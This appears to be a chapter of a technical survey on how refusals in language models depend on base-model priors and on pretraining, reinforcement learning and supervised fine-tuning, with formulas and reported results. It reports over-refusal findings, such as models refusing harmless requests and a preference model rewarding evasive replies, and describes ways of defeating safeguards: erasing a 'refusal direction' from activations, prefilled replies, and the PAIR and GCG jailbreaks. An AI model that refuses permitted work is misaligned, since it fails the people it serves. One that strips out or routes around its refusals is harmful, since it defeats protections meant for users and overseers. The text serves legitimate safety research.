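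### The refusal direction in base models

Researchers have also looked inside base models for the mechanism that produces refusals in chat models. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones. For each of 13 chat models, they selected the layer and token position where this difference worked best, which gave them a single "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the activations made the models stop refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the benefits of yoga.

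Arditi and colleagues then took the refusal directions from four chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models. The base models' activations also pointed strongly along these directions on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. The researchers conclude that safety training repurposes an existing representation. But this result shows only that base models distinguish the two kinds of request, since a model could represent a request as harmful and comply anyway.

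In the 2024 test of three base models, the researchers also extracted one direction from each base model and another from its chat version, using 32 pairs of instructions. Adding either direction to a base model's activations raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and made it refuse harmless ones too. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, erasing either direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. Chat training seems mostly to have strengthened an existing mechanism in these two models.

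In LLaMA 1, adding a refusal direction produced refusals, but erasing one barely changed the refusal rate. In Vicuna, erasing the model's own refusal direction removed refusals, but erasing LLaMA 1's did not. The researchers suggest that chat training gave Vicuna new or additional mechanisms for refusing, perhaps because LLaMA 1's training data contained no ChatGPT refusals.

A lack of ChatGPT transcripts can't be the only reason the refusal direction transfers inconsistently, because in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, behaves much like LLaMA 1. Adding the base model's refusal direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, but erasing it lowered refusals of harmful ones only from 21% to 17%. Erasing the same direction from the instruction-tuned model lowered the refusal rate only from 98% to 95%.

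The paper concludes that a base model's refusal direction has limited use in chat models, and it cites similar tests on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B as confirmation. The Gemma result supports this, since erasing the base direction only reduced the chat model's refusals from 98% to 87%. In Qwen, erasing it reduced refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% that remained after erasing the chat model's own direction, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that three training methods each moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and away from one another's, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

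Yu and colleagues searched for individual neurons instead of a direction. They trained a mask to split each base model's neurons into a small part that refuses harmful requests on its own and a remainder that complies. The small part, less than 1% of the neurons, refused every request in a test on new prompts. Switching it off in the full model cut refusals on HarmBench from 55% to 0% in Llama-3-8B and from 61% to 0.6% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

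These figures are less conclusive than they look because the search optimised the mask to produce this division. It used 100 harmful requests with example refusals and harmful answers, and may have assembled a refusing network that the intact model doesn't normally use. Separate searches on the same model also found sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26%. For comparison, switching off the same number of random neurons left Llama-3-8B refusing 38% of requests, a much smaller effect than the mask had. It left Qwen-2.5-7B refusing only 23%, so almost any damage easily disrupted refusals in that base model.

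The log-odds formula concerns only the probabilities of responses, so it doesn't require a base model and its chat version to share a mechanism. The internal evidence helps show whether the refusals seen after training are the base model's own refusals made more common. This seems true of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, but training appears to have also built something new in the two Llama models.

### Raising the prior during pretraining

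Developers who think the prior is too low can raise it by adding refusals to the pretraining text, as Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did in *Safety Pretraining*. To build a dataset called RefuseWeb, they took web pages that their classifiers rated as seriously harmful and had a language model turn each into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, explains why and sometimes offers an alternative. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher, which should help the pattern carry over to other formats. A companion dataset, Moral Education, contains the same dialogues rewritten as articles with an ethical lesson.

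The log-odds formula expresses the effect of such data in units of reward. Raising the prior probability of refusal from 0.001 to 0.1 adds 4.7 to its log-odds. At β = 0.1, increasing the reward gap by 0.47 would have the same effect on the target.

With the whole package, attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The package also included about 100 billion tokens of harmful text rewritten to explain its dangers, a special tag for unsafe passages, and filtering, so we can't attribute the drop to the refusals. Maini and colleagues found that the models became somewhat less helpful because they refused too much, as we would expect if the new data had also raised the refusal prior on harmless prompts.

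Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that even perfectly clean data would not be enough to prevent unsafe answers. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects in which stating that a drug causes heart failure counts as safe, but telling someone who asks how to cause heart failure does not. They removed all the unsafe answers from the pretraining text and then fine-tuned the model to refuse such requests. The model still gave unsafe answers to 30.6% of requests when the attacker wrote the first word or marker of its reply, and to 43.2% after further training on harmless data. It had learned to answer by reversing the safe statements. If real models generalise in the same way, filtering can make compliance less likely but won't remove it, which limits how much filtering can change the refusal prior.

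Their alternative is to insert a short safety label into the pretraining text about every hundred words. A small classifier labels the preceding passage "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category. The document ends after an unsafe label. This reduced the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2% in the artificial world.

Li and colleagues also pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text. Combining the method with fine-tuning examples that contained the same kind of verdict made attacks on these models succeed much less often. The models did not necessarily refuse more often, though, because an attack also fails when a model writes "Unsafe" and stops without declining the request. The method could therefore greatly reduce harmful answers without changing the refusal prior.

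After supervised fine-tuning that included safety examples, the ordinary model, the model with safety verdicts and Maini and colleagues' model all had attack success rates near zero on direct harmful requests. They differed only under attack, for instance when an attacker wrote the start of the answer. On direct requests, the fine-tuning examples were enough to hide any effect the three kinds of pretraining had on the prior.

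## Why reinforcement learning can miss refusals it would reward

RLHF can miss a target made up mostly of refusals because it is usually on-policy, meaning that the model learns only from responses it has recently sampled. A reward for refusing therefore has no effect until the model samples a refusal.

### The chance of sampling a refusal

GRPO, the algorithm in several of the experiments below, samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. Most versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. GRPO uses the result as the response's weight in the update, which makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. If one refusal scores 1 and the other 15 responses score 0, the refusal has a weight of about 3.9 and the others have about −0.26 each, so even a single refusal is strongly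 reinforced.

But if every response in the group gets the same score, all the weights are zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update, as *The Halt Vector* (2026) notes for groups of eight. The KL penalty still applies, but it only pulls the model back towards the reference model.

If the refusal prior is p, a group of n samples contains at least one refusal with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses groups of 16 and a run of a thousand groups.

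| Refusal prior | Groups of 16 with a refusal | Expected refusals in 16,000 samples | Chance of any refusal in 16,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 1,600 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 160 | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 16 | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 1.6 | 80% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.016 | 1.6% |

With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.05, the target distribution gives refusal a probability of 99.8% even when its prior probability is one in a million. At that prior rate, a run of 16,000 samples would still have a 98.4% chance of containing no refusals. Changing the reward or β would not help, because neither affects what the model samples at the start.

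The same arithmetic applies late in training. Once a model refuses 99.9% of the time, only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain a non-refusal, so removing the last harmful answers is as hard as finding the first refusals.

*S-GRPO* (2026) describes the same problem in models that answer questions about images in specialised fields, where correct answers can be so rare that every sample in a group fails and learning stalls.

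### When the reward model has never compared a refusal

Samples also matter earlier, when developers train the reward model on people's judgements of paired responses. If people never compare a refusal with another response, the reward model still scores refusals, but only by extrapolating from comparisons of other kinds of text.

Suppose developers draw one pair of responses for each of 33,000 dangerous prompts, the number of reward-model prompts in the InstructGPT recipe. With a refusal prior of one in a thousand, about 66 pairs would contain exactly one refusal. With a prior of one in a million, the expected number is 0.066.

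More sampling during reinforcement learning would not correct this error, because the reward is part of the target. If the reward model has learned from other prompts that people dislike unhelpful replies, the target may favour compliance. Developers can avoid this by adding comparisons that contain refusals, or by scoring refusals with a fixed rule, such as a list of stock phrases.

### Slow learning from exact gradients

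Suppose an algorithm could calculate the average effect of every possible response, with no sampling at all. This is called using exact gradients. Let L be the current log-odds of refusal and L_ref the log-odds under the reference model, and assume again that all refusals earn r_R and everything else earns r_C. If training changes only L, the slope of the KL-penalised objective J is

$$\frac{dJ}{dL}=p(1-p)\left[(r_R-r_C)-\beta\,(L-L_{\mathrm{ref}})\right],$$

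where p is now the current probability of refusal. The bracket is zero exactly when L equals the log-odds formula's answer, so training stops at the target. But the factor p(1 − p) controls the speed. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the target is 10 units of log-odds away whatever the prior. With a prior of 0.001 and a learning rate of 1, the first step covers only a thousandth of a unit.

Each step is larger than the last because p grows, so most of the training time passes while p is still small. Without the KL penalty, reaching even odds takes about 1,000 steps from a prior of 0.001 and about a million from a prior of one in a million. These counts depend on the learning rate and assume that training moves a single number, but the inverse proportionality between steps and prior is more general. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a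 2020 proof by Mei and colleagues that training can stay near an inferior response for a number of steps inversely proportional to the best response's initial probability.

Making refusals a thousand times rarer only doubles the reward gap needed for even odds, but it multiplies the number of samples and steps needed by about a thousand.

### Response coverage can get worse during training

Huang and colleagues measure how easily a model finds its best responses with a quantity called response coverage:

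$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\mid x)}\right].$$

Here 𝒴\*ₓ is the set of responses that tie for the highest reward on prompt x. The fraction is the average number of samples the model needs to produce one of them, so lower is better. If all refusals tie for the top score, the fraction is 1/p. If the reward model scores one particular wording highest, only that wording counts and coverage is worse.

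The formula averages 1/p, not p, so a few prompts with a very small p can dominate it. The two hypothetical base models both refuse 48% of the time, but coverage is about 2.1 for the one with the same prior on every prompt and about 520,000 for the one with a prior of one in a million on 52 of the 100 prompts.

A model that starts with good coverage can lose it during reinforcement learning, even though training is supposed to make high-scoring responses more common. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO and GRPO descend. In their example, the best response can become exponentially rarer while the average reward keeps rising. They call this coverage collapse, and it happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty to the base model.

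In their worked example, one prompt has 102 possible responses. The best has reward 1 and initial probability 1/16, the second-best has reward 0.8 and probability 1/3, and the other hundred have reward 0 and share the remaining probability. REINFORCE changes each response's score inside the softmax by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which starts at about 0.33. The best response gains 0.0625 × 0.67, or about 0.042, while the second-best gains 0.333 × 0.47, or about 0.157, almost four times as much, because it is more common. Since probabilities must sum to one, the best response becomes less likely from the first step, even though the average reward rises.

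The target in this example gives the best response about 95% of the probability, so the objective is not the problem. Training takes 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Periodically resetting the reference to the current model reduces this to 2,911 steps.

The case in the proof is more extreme. The best response starts with probability 1/6, and another, whose reward is only 3ε lower, starts at 1/3. Here ε is the shortfall in average reward we are willing to accept. For ε = 0.0001, the best response's probability must fall below one in ten billion before the model can settle within ε of the maximum. Even at the largest learning rate the theorem allows, settling takes more than 50 billion steps. Yet 26 responses drawn from the original model would include the best one 99% of the time.

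The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the model can get so close to the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak. A penalty that weak starts to raise the probability of the best response again only after that response has become exponentially rare.

The best response starts with a probability of one in six, so none of this is about rare behaviour. The theorem applies to refusals most naturally when they compete with other harmless replies, such as vague or aimless text that scores almost as well. Training could then make a model harmless while pushing its probability of refusing towards zero, and a developer watching the average reward would see only improvement. The danger is smaller when refusals compete only with harmful answers that score much worse. In the two-group equation, the log-odds of refusal rise at every small step until they reach the target.

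The proof also assumes that every response has its own adjustable score, whereas a language model shares weights among similar responses. Huang and colleagues expect the collapse in real training because the example is so simple, but they did not measure it there.

### Two attempts to teach refusal by reward

In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests without any supervised examples, and called this version AlphaAlign-Zero. They wrapped every request in a template instructing the model to reason about safety before answering and, if the question is unsafe, to "respond like" the supplied sentence "Sorry, I can't comply".

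The model earns reward for following the format, gains more for refusing a harmful request, and loses the same amount for refusing a harmless one. A program detects refusals by looking for about twenty stock phrases, including the one in the template. The training set had about 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests, plus the XSTest questions. Training used eight samples per prompt and PPO, an algorithm that compares each reward with a prediction from a second network. Fewer than 200 steps were enough for large gains.

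Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting model was substantially safer than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Alibaba had put through its full post-training. But that baseline was easy to attack. PAIR, a method in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past refusals, succeeded against it 67.7% of the time.

The second experiment comes from *RULE* (2025), in which Zhang, Jin and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about a topic it should "forget", such as the novelist Stephen King, while still answering questions about other authors. They argue that language models "rarely generate refusals spontaneously", so their full method begins with supervised fine-tuning on refusals before reinforcement learning. To test whether the supervised stage matters, they removed it and started GRPO directly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

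In one variant they put nothing in its place. In another, they sampled with a system prompt that told the model to reject questions about the topic, then trained on the questions without that prompt. The table compares how much each model's answers still overlap with the correct answers, not how often each model refuses.

| Training | Forbidden questions (lower is better) | Related permitted questions (higher is better) |
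|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Supervised refusals only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with prompted samples | 44.2 | 65.5 |
| Supervised refusals, then reinforcement learning | 27.7 | 73.7 |

Reinforcement learning alone barely changed the model, as we would expect if it almost never sampled a refusal. The run was also short, with 20 updates on batches of 32 prompts. Even with eight samples for each of those 640 prompts, a model with a refusal prior of 0.001 would have produced only about five refusals.

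The reward made matters worse because, on forbidden questions, half of it was for refusing and half for mentioning the topic by name. An ordinary answer therefore earned 0.5 if it named Stephen King and 0 if it didn't. The scores in a group without refusals could still differ, but training on that difference reinforced saying the name rather than refusing.

### Did the prompt make the difference?

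In AlphaAlign-Zero, the template stayed in place during training, so the relevant prior was the probability of refusing given both the request and the template. Zhang and colleagues say they designed the template partly to make correct responses more likely at the start. With eight samples per prompt, a refusal prior of 0.083 is enough for half the groups to contain a refusal, and a template that contains the refusal sentence could easily raise the prior that far. Vicuna's system prompt, which contained no refusal, was enough to make Pythia 12B refuse every harmful request.

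AlphaAlign-Zero's training record also suggests that refusals were common. The model recognised harmful requests early on, and its rate of refusing harmless ones kept falling, so it must have refused many harmless requests at first. Its main task was therefore to learn when to refuse.

RULE attributes its weaker result to the missing prompt, suggesting that without a lasting signal to refuse, the model treated refusals as arbitrary variation and did not learn them as a policy. In the main text, the prompt is present during online sampling, but according to the appendix it was used only for the initial samples and then discarded. If the appendix is right, the model soon returned to sampling from questions without the prompt, where refusals were rare.

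While it lasted, the prompt still closed about 62% of the gap between reinforcement learning alone and the full method on forbidden questions, and it beat supervised fine-tuning alone. This is better evidence for the importance of the starting probability than any comparison between the two papers, because the model and reward were the same. But the prompted variant did worst on permitted questions, so part of its gain may come from refusing or giving worse answers in general.

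The papers differ in too many other ways for a comparison to settle the question. AlphaAlign-Zero refused dangerous requests, which base models such as the larger Qwen-2.5-7B often refuse without further training, so Qwen2.5-3B might have sampled enough refusals without a template. But an instruction-tuned model is unlikely to refuse a question about a novelist. The runs also differed in length and reward. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same requests with the template kept, dropped or absent, and count refusals before the first update.

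*How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026), a study of question answering, comes closer to such a test. GRPO without a helpful prompt scored zero, even with a more generous reward. With both the prompt and the more generous reward, it reached 37.1, 55.4 and 34.0 on three benchmarks. But with the stricter reward, GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received no reward at any step, even with a prompt.

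Developers can also make prompted refusals last by training on them directly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes ThinkSafe, a 2026 method that adds an instruction to refuse, filters the responses with a safety classifier, and fine-tunes the model on what remains. Anthropic's Constitutional AI also includes a supervised stage, before reinforcement learning, partly to reduce the need for exploration.

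### Safety training from models that already refuse

Other researchers have made models safer by reinforcement learning without a supervised safety stage, but they did not start from base models. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They used the requests but not the example responses from STAR-1, a safety dataset, and scored the model's own responses with an existing reward model.

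On AIR-Bench, a test of 314 kinds of risk, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 26% of requests before this training and 66% afterwards, compared with 59% after supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1's examples. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 40% to 58%, compared with 51% after supervised fine-tuning. The DeepSeek model's score on AIME24, a mathematics competition, also rose slightly, from 46.3% to 49.5%.

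These results show that a separate supervised safety stage is not always necessary, and that reward can work better than examples. They provide little evidence about rare refusals, because both models already refused often. With a prior refusal probability of 0.26, a group of 16 responses would contain a refusal more than 99% of the time. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward model's coverage may affect the outcome, which is another case of the problem of extrapolated rewards.

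AlphaAlign's main experiments likewise began with instruction-tuned models. Before reinforcement learning, plain harmful requests from AdvBench succeeded against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only 0.96% of the time, so the model already refused nearly all of them. Reinforcement learning extended this behaviour to disguised requests. PAIR's success rate fell from 67.7% to 4.6%, and GCG's fell from 49.0% to 0.8%. GCG appends a string of computer-generated characters to the request. The model also became slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests.

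In a harder case, from *CHASE* (2026), an instruction-tuned model refused none of a set of harmful requests that an attacker had rewritten to get past its training. Most groups of sampled responses gave GRPO almost no signal because the responses in each group scored alike, but after training the model refused 48% of the rewritten requests.

Two explanations fit the sampling arithmetic. The model may have sampled a few refusals and learned from them, since a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a small positive prior. Or it may have learned from requests that it already refused sometimes, and the shared weights carried the behaviour over to other requests. The table of sampling chances treats each prompt separately, so it underestimates the chance of a refusal wherever such transfer occurs. The CHASE researchers still found the refusals inconsistent, and then collected the best ones for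 supervised fine-tuning.

Transfer could matter even more for base models. If a base model refuses half of the harmful requests it receives and almost never refuses the rest, rewarding refusals of the first half might teach it to refuse the others too. To find out, researchers could measure the model's prior probability of refusing each request, train only on the requests where that probability is high, and test the others without a template.

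## What supervised fine-tuning on refusals does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on refusals written by a person or another model, so the model doesn't have to sample a refusal first. Training on these refusals raises their probability, however low it was. This gives SFT a large advantage when refusals are rare, though not necessarily when they are already common.

### The two directions of KL divergence

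Let q be the distribution from which the example responses come. SFT maximises the average log-probability of the examples, which is equivalent to minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

KL-penalised reward training minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the model to the target, D_KL(π‖π\*). SFT therefore weights each error by how often the response appears in the examples, whereas reward training weights it by how often the model already gives the response. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) sets out both objectives and calls SFT "mode-covering" and reinforcement learning "mode-seeking".

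That paper assumes that the examples come from π\* itself, so a sufficiently flexible model would end at the same distribution under either objective. In practice, annotators or other models write the examples, so SFT usually differs in the distribution it ends at as well as in how it gets there.

To compare the routes alone, suppose that q and π\* both refuse 96% of the time, and ignore differences in wording. If the model refuses once in a thousand samples, the SFT divergence is 6.5 nats. If it refuses once in a million, the divergence is 13.1 nats. It grows without limit as refusals disappear, and *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for any group of responses the examples contain. The reward-training divergence is 3.21 nats in the first case and 3.22 in the second, and it can't go higher. Making refusals a thousand times more common barely reduces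 it, so the reward-training objective gives the model little push to refuse more often.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to match a teacher's probabilities and varied only the direction of the divergence. On news facts the model didn't already know, it reached 38% accuracy with the SFT direction and 11% with the reverse. On tool use, where it already scored 34%, it reached 66% with the SFT direction and 56% with the reverse. Direction mattered more where the model lacked the ability, as the formulas would suggest. But an unknown news fact is a harder case than a refusal, which base models often produce unaided.

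### How fast each objective works

We can calculate the difference in speed by again letting training change a single number, the log-odds of refusal L. If every example is a refusal, SFT maximises ln p, where p is the current probability of refusal, and the slope of ln p with respect to L is 1 − p. For reward training with a reward gap of 1 and no KL penalty, the slope is p(1 − p). With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1,

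$$\frac{dL}{dt}=1-p\;\;\text{(SFT)},\qquad \frac{dL}{dt}=p(1-p)\;\;\text{(reward)}.$$

Substitute p = e^L/(1 + e^L) and integrate from the starting log-odds L₀ to zero, where refusal has even odds:

$$T_{\mathrm{SFT}}=1-L_0-e^{L_0},\qquad T_{\mathrm{reward}}=e^{-L_0}-2L_0-e^{L_0}.$$

| Starting probability of refusal | Time to even odds, SFT | Time to even odds, reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
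| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.000001 | 14.8 | about 1,000,000 |

When the starting probability of refusal, p, is small, SFT takes time roughly proportional to ln(1/p), while reward training takes time roughly proportional to 1/p. When p is 0.3, SFT is only about two and a half times as fast as reward training.

SFT makes refusals common quickly, but its advantage over reward training also nearly disappears once they are. Raising the probability of refusal from one half to 0.999 takes about 1,005 units of time under SFT and 1,013 under reward training, because the factor 1 − p slows both as the remaining harmful answers become rare.

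*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) offers another explanation of the difference. It rewrites SFT as reward training in which only the example response earns a reward, weighted by one over that response's probability. It attributes SFT's weaker generalisation to this weight becoming too large for improbable responses. But *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the weight cancels in expectation. A response with probability p would appear in a fraction p of samples, each with weight 1/p, so its average contribution stays bounded. In the one-number case, the SFT slope never exceeds 1, however rare refusals are.

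The source of the examples matters as much as the objective. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that SFT on a model's own successful responses has the same gradient as REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, apart from a factor equal to the fraction of samples that succeed. For refusals that fraction is about p, which accounts for the whole difference in speed between SFT and REINFORCE. Developers who fine-tune a model on its own refusals therefore get large steps, but at a prior of 0.001 they need about a thousand samples to find each example. SFT avoids this sampling only if the refusals come from another source, such as an annotator, another model, or the same model with a different prompt.

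### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a different prompt. They gave requests designed to elicit harmful responses to a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, then told it to criticise its draft for anything harmful or illegal and rewrite it. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model's draft recommends an app, while the revision calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it.

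In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", a model critiqued and revised its response to each of 182,831 harmful prompts four times, each time using one of 16 written principles drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. Critiques improved the revisions of smaller models, but large models did about as well without writing a critique first.

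Reinforcement learning came next. The fine-tuned model generated pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and another model chose the less harmful of each pair according to a principle. A preference model learned from these choices and from human judgements of helpfulness, and its scores served as the reward.

Bai and colleagues say the supervised stage was mainly meant to change the model's response distribution, "to reduce the need for exploration" and shorten the reinforcement learning. This matches the sampling arithmetic. The instructions to criticise and revise make a harmless answer likely, and SFT then makes it likely without them.

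With SFT alone, the model was still more harmful than a comparison model trained by RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness. The model that went through both stages was significantly less harmful than either.

The comparison model is also evidence that refusals don't require demonstrations. It went from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no supervised stage, yet it often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that". The researchers suspect that crowdworkers had taught the preference model to reward evasiveness.

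This run's training prompts included about 674,000 harmful ones, so sampling one response to each would produce about 670 refusals even if the prior probability of refusal were only 0.001. Without the pretrained model's refusal rate, we can't tell whether reward made rare refusals common or reinforced refusals that were already common.

### Llama 2 and context distillation

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers began the model's safety training with human demonstrations, in which annotators wrote prompts that might provoke unsafe behaviour and safe responses to them. After only a few thousand demonstrations, the developers switched entirely to RLHF, because the model's safe responses were often already more detailed than an average annotator's.

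The report says that the demonstrations also provided a basis for collecting good preference data. When the pairs include safe responses, the reward model extrapolates less. But the demonstrations were only a first step, as in Constitutional AI. An early supervised version still wrote a scam email asking for $10,000, while a later version trained with RLHF refused.

Developers can also create examples by context distillation, which trains a prompt's effect into the model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the method, using a prompt of 14 fictional conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. None of the conversations contained a refusal of a dangerous request, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. The researchers then trained the model to reproduce, without the prompt, the probabilities it had with the prompt. If p₀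 is the original model, C the prompt and X the text that follows, the loss is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

This is the same direction as in SFT. If a prompt raises the probability of refusal from 0.001 to 0.3, successful distillation makes 0.3 the new starting probability, even though nobody has written any refusals.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), every RLHF run started from a context-distilled model. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and the researchers thought it might be unnecessary. Because the penalty was so weak, distillation probably helped by providing a better initial policy rather than changing the target. For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues dropped context distillation from their RLHF runs because reinforcement learning improved the models much more.

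Meta used a narrower version. It put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before adversarial prompts, then fine-tuned the model on the resulting answers with that sentence removed from the prompts. Some answers became vague or overcautious, so Meta kept a new answer only if its safety reward model scored it above the original answer.

### How many examples are enough

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and responses mixed with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, with no clear loss on general tests.

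Adding more safety examples made the model more likely to treat safe questions as dangerous. LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned with 2,000 safety examples, responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe questions that resembled dangerous ones. Training on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" also gave less protection against instructions, such as one to write a guide to breaking in, than training on instructions did.

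When the model was fine-tuned without any safety examples, 44 of its first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. But the base LLaMA 7B refused about half of the harmful requests in the 2024 test of base models. The tests used different requests and templates, but ordinary instruction tuning may have made refusals rarer. We would expect this from the SFT objective, because training only on helpful answers lowers the probability of other responses, including refusals.

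*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on newer base models, using 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B resisted 75%. But the models also rejected more than 20% of safe prompts that looked harmful.

Lu and colleagues also tracked the total probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to a fixed list of refusals during training. Even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms, this total reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. Their explanation is that the model represents the prompts similarly, so an update that makes it more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse similar ones. The log-odds formula can't predict this because it treats each prompt separately.

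The number of examples needed also depends on pretraining. Meta's developers report that models trained on less aggressively filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. That is surprising if filtering raises the refusal prior by removing harmful answers. It may be because training on more harmful text makes a model better at recognising harmful requests.

### Training on responses without requests

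If a few hundred examples are enough, the model may already have much of the knowledge it needs in order to refuse. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tested this by training models on responses without the requests that prompted them. Each response followed only a marker for the assistant's turn, so no example showed which requests to refuse.

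In one set of runs, they added 500 of Bianchi and colleagues' refusals to 1,000 responses from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table gives average refusal rates on four sets of unsafe requests.

| Base model | Responses only, no refusals added | Responses only, 500 refusals added | Requests and responses, 500 refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 62% | 91% |
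| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 21% | 49% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 45% | 90% |

An and colleagues conclude that response-only training approaches the results of paired training. In these runs, it does so for Gemma-2-9B but falls far short for the other three models. With a different set of ordinary responses, Llama-3.1-8B refused more often after response-only training (85%) than after paired training (77%), so the gap also depends on the data.

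Gemma-2-9B's result is still hard to explain unless the base model could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A third of its training responses were refusals, but it refused 88% of unsafe requests and 32% of safe ones that superficially resembled them. If it had learned only to refuse a third of the time, it would have refused both kinds of request equally often. The examples made refusals more likely overall, and what the model had learned in pretraining mostly determined which requests it refused. The other models clearly learned more about when to refuse from seeing the requests.

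### What the example responses contain

A typical example refusal opens with a statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two parts. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the responses. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Safety responses contain | Complied with harmful requests (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct) | Complied with safe requests that look harmful (XSTest, OKTest) |
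|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Statement and reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |

Training on reasons alone greatly reduced unnecessary refusals but slightly increased compliance on one of the harmful sets. Unnecessary refusals fell further when the reason named the requested act. Compliance on the safe XSTest questions reached 80% with responses that said counterfeiting money is illegal, rather than that "this kind of behavior" is illegal.

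Kim and Kim argue that a model trained on stock refusals learns to associate them with alarming words, whereas refusals that give a reason tie its response more closely to what the user wants. A model trained with SFT reproduces whatever patterns its examples contain, including ones the developers didn't intend.

OpenAI's safe completions give the model more ways to respond. In the supervised stage that Yuan and colleagues describe, a reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy. It chooses between answering directly, giving only high-level guidance, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe answers, and training uses the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the prompt. This resembles context distillation, with the policy as the context.

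In a controlled comparison, safe-completion training produced safer responses than refusal training on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe responses on openly malicious ones. But the two models were also trained with different rewards, so we can't attribute the improvement to the fine-tuning examples.

### Whether SFT is Bayesian updating

In the Bayesian reading of RLHF, the unknown quantity is the response, and the reward acts as evidence about it. SFT also has a Bayesian reading, but in that case the unknown quantity is the model's parameters, θ. Given a prior over parameters and examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), Bayes' rule gives

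$$P(\theta\mid\text{examples})\propto P(\theta)\prod_i \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

SFT is closer than RLHF to a textbook Bayesian calculation in one respect, because its likelihood is the probability of observed data. The term that acts as the likelihood in RLHF, exp(r/β), is generally not such a probability.

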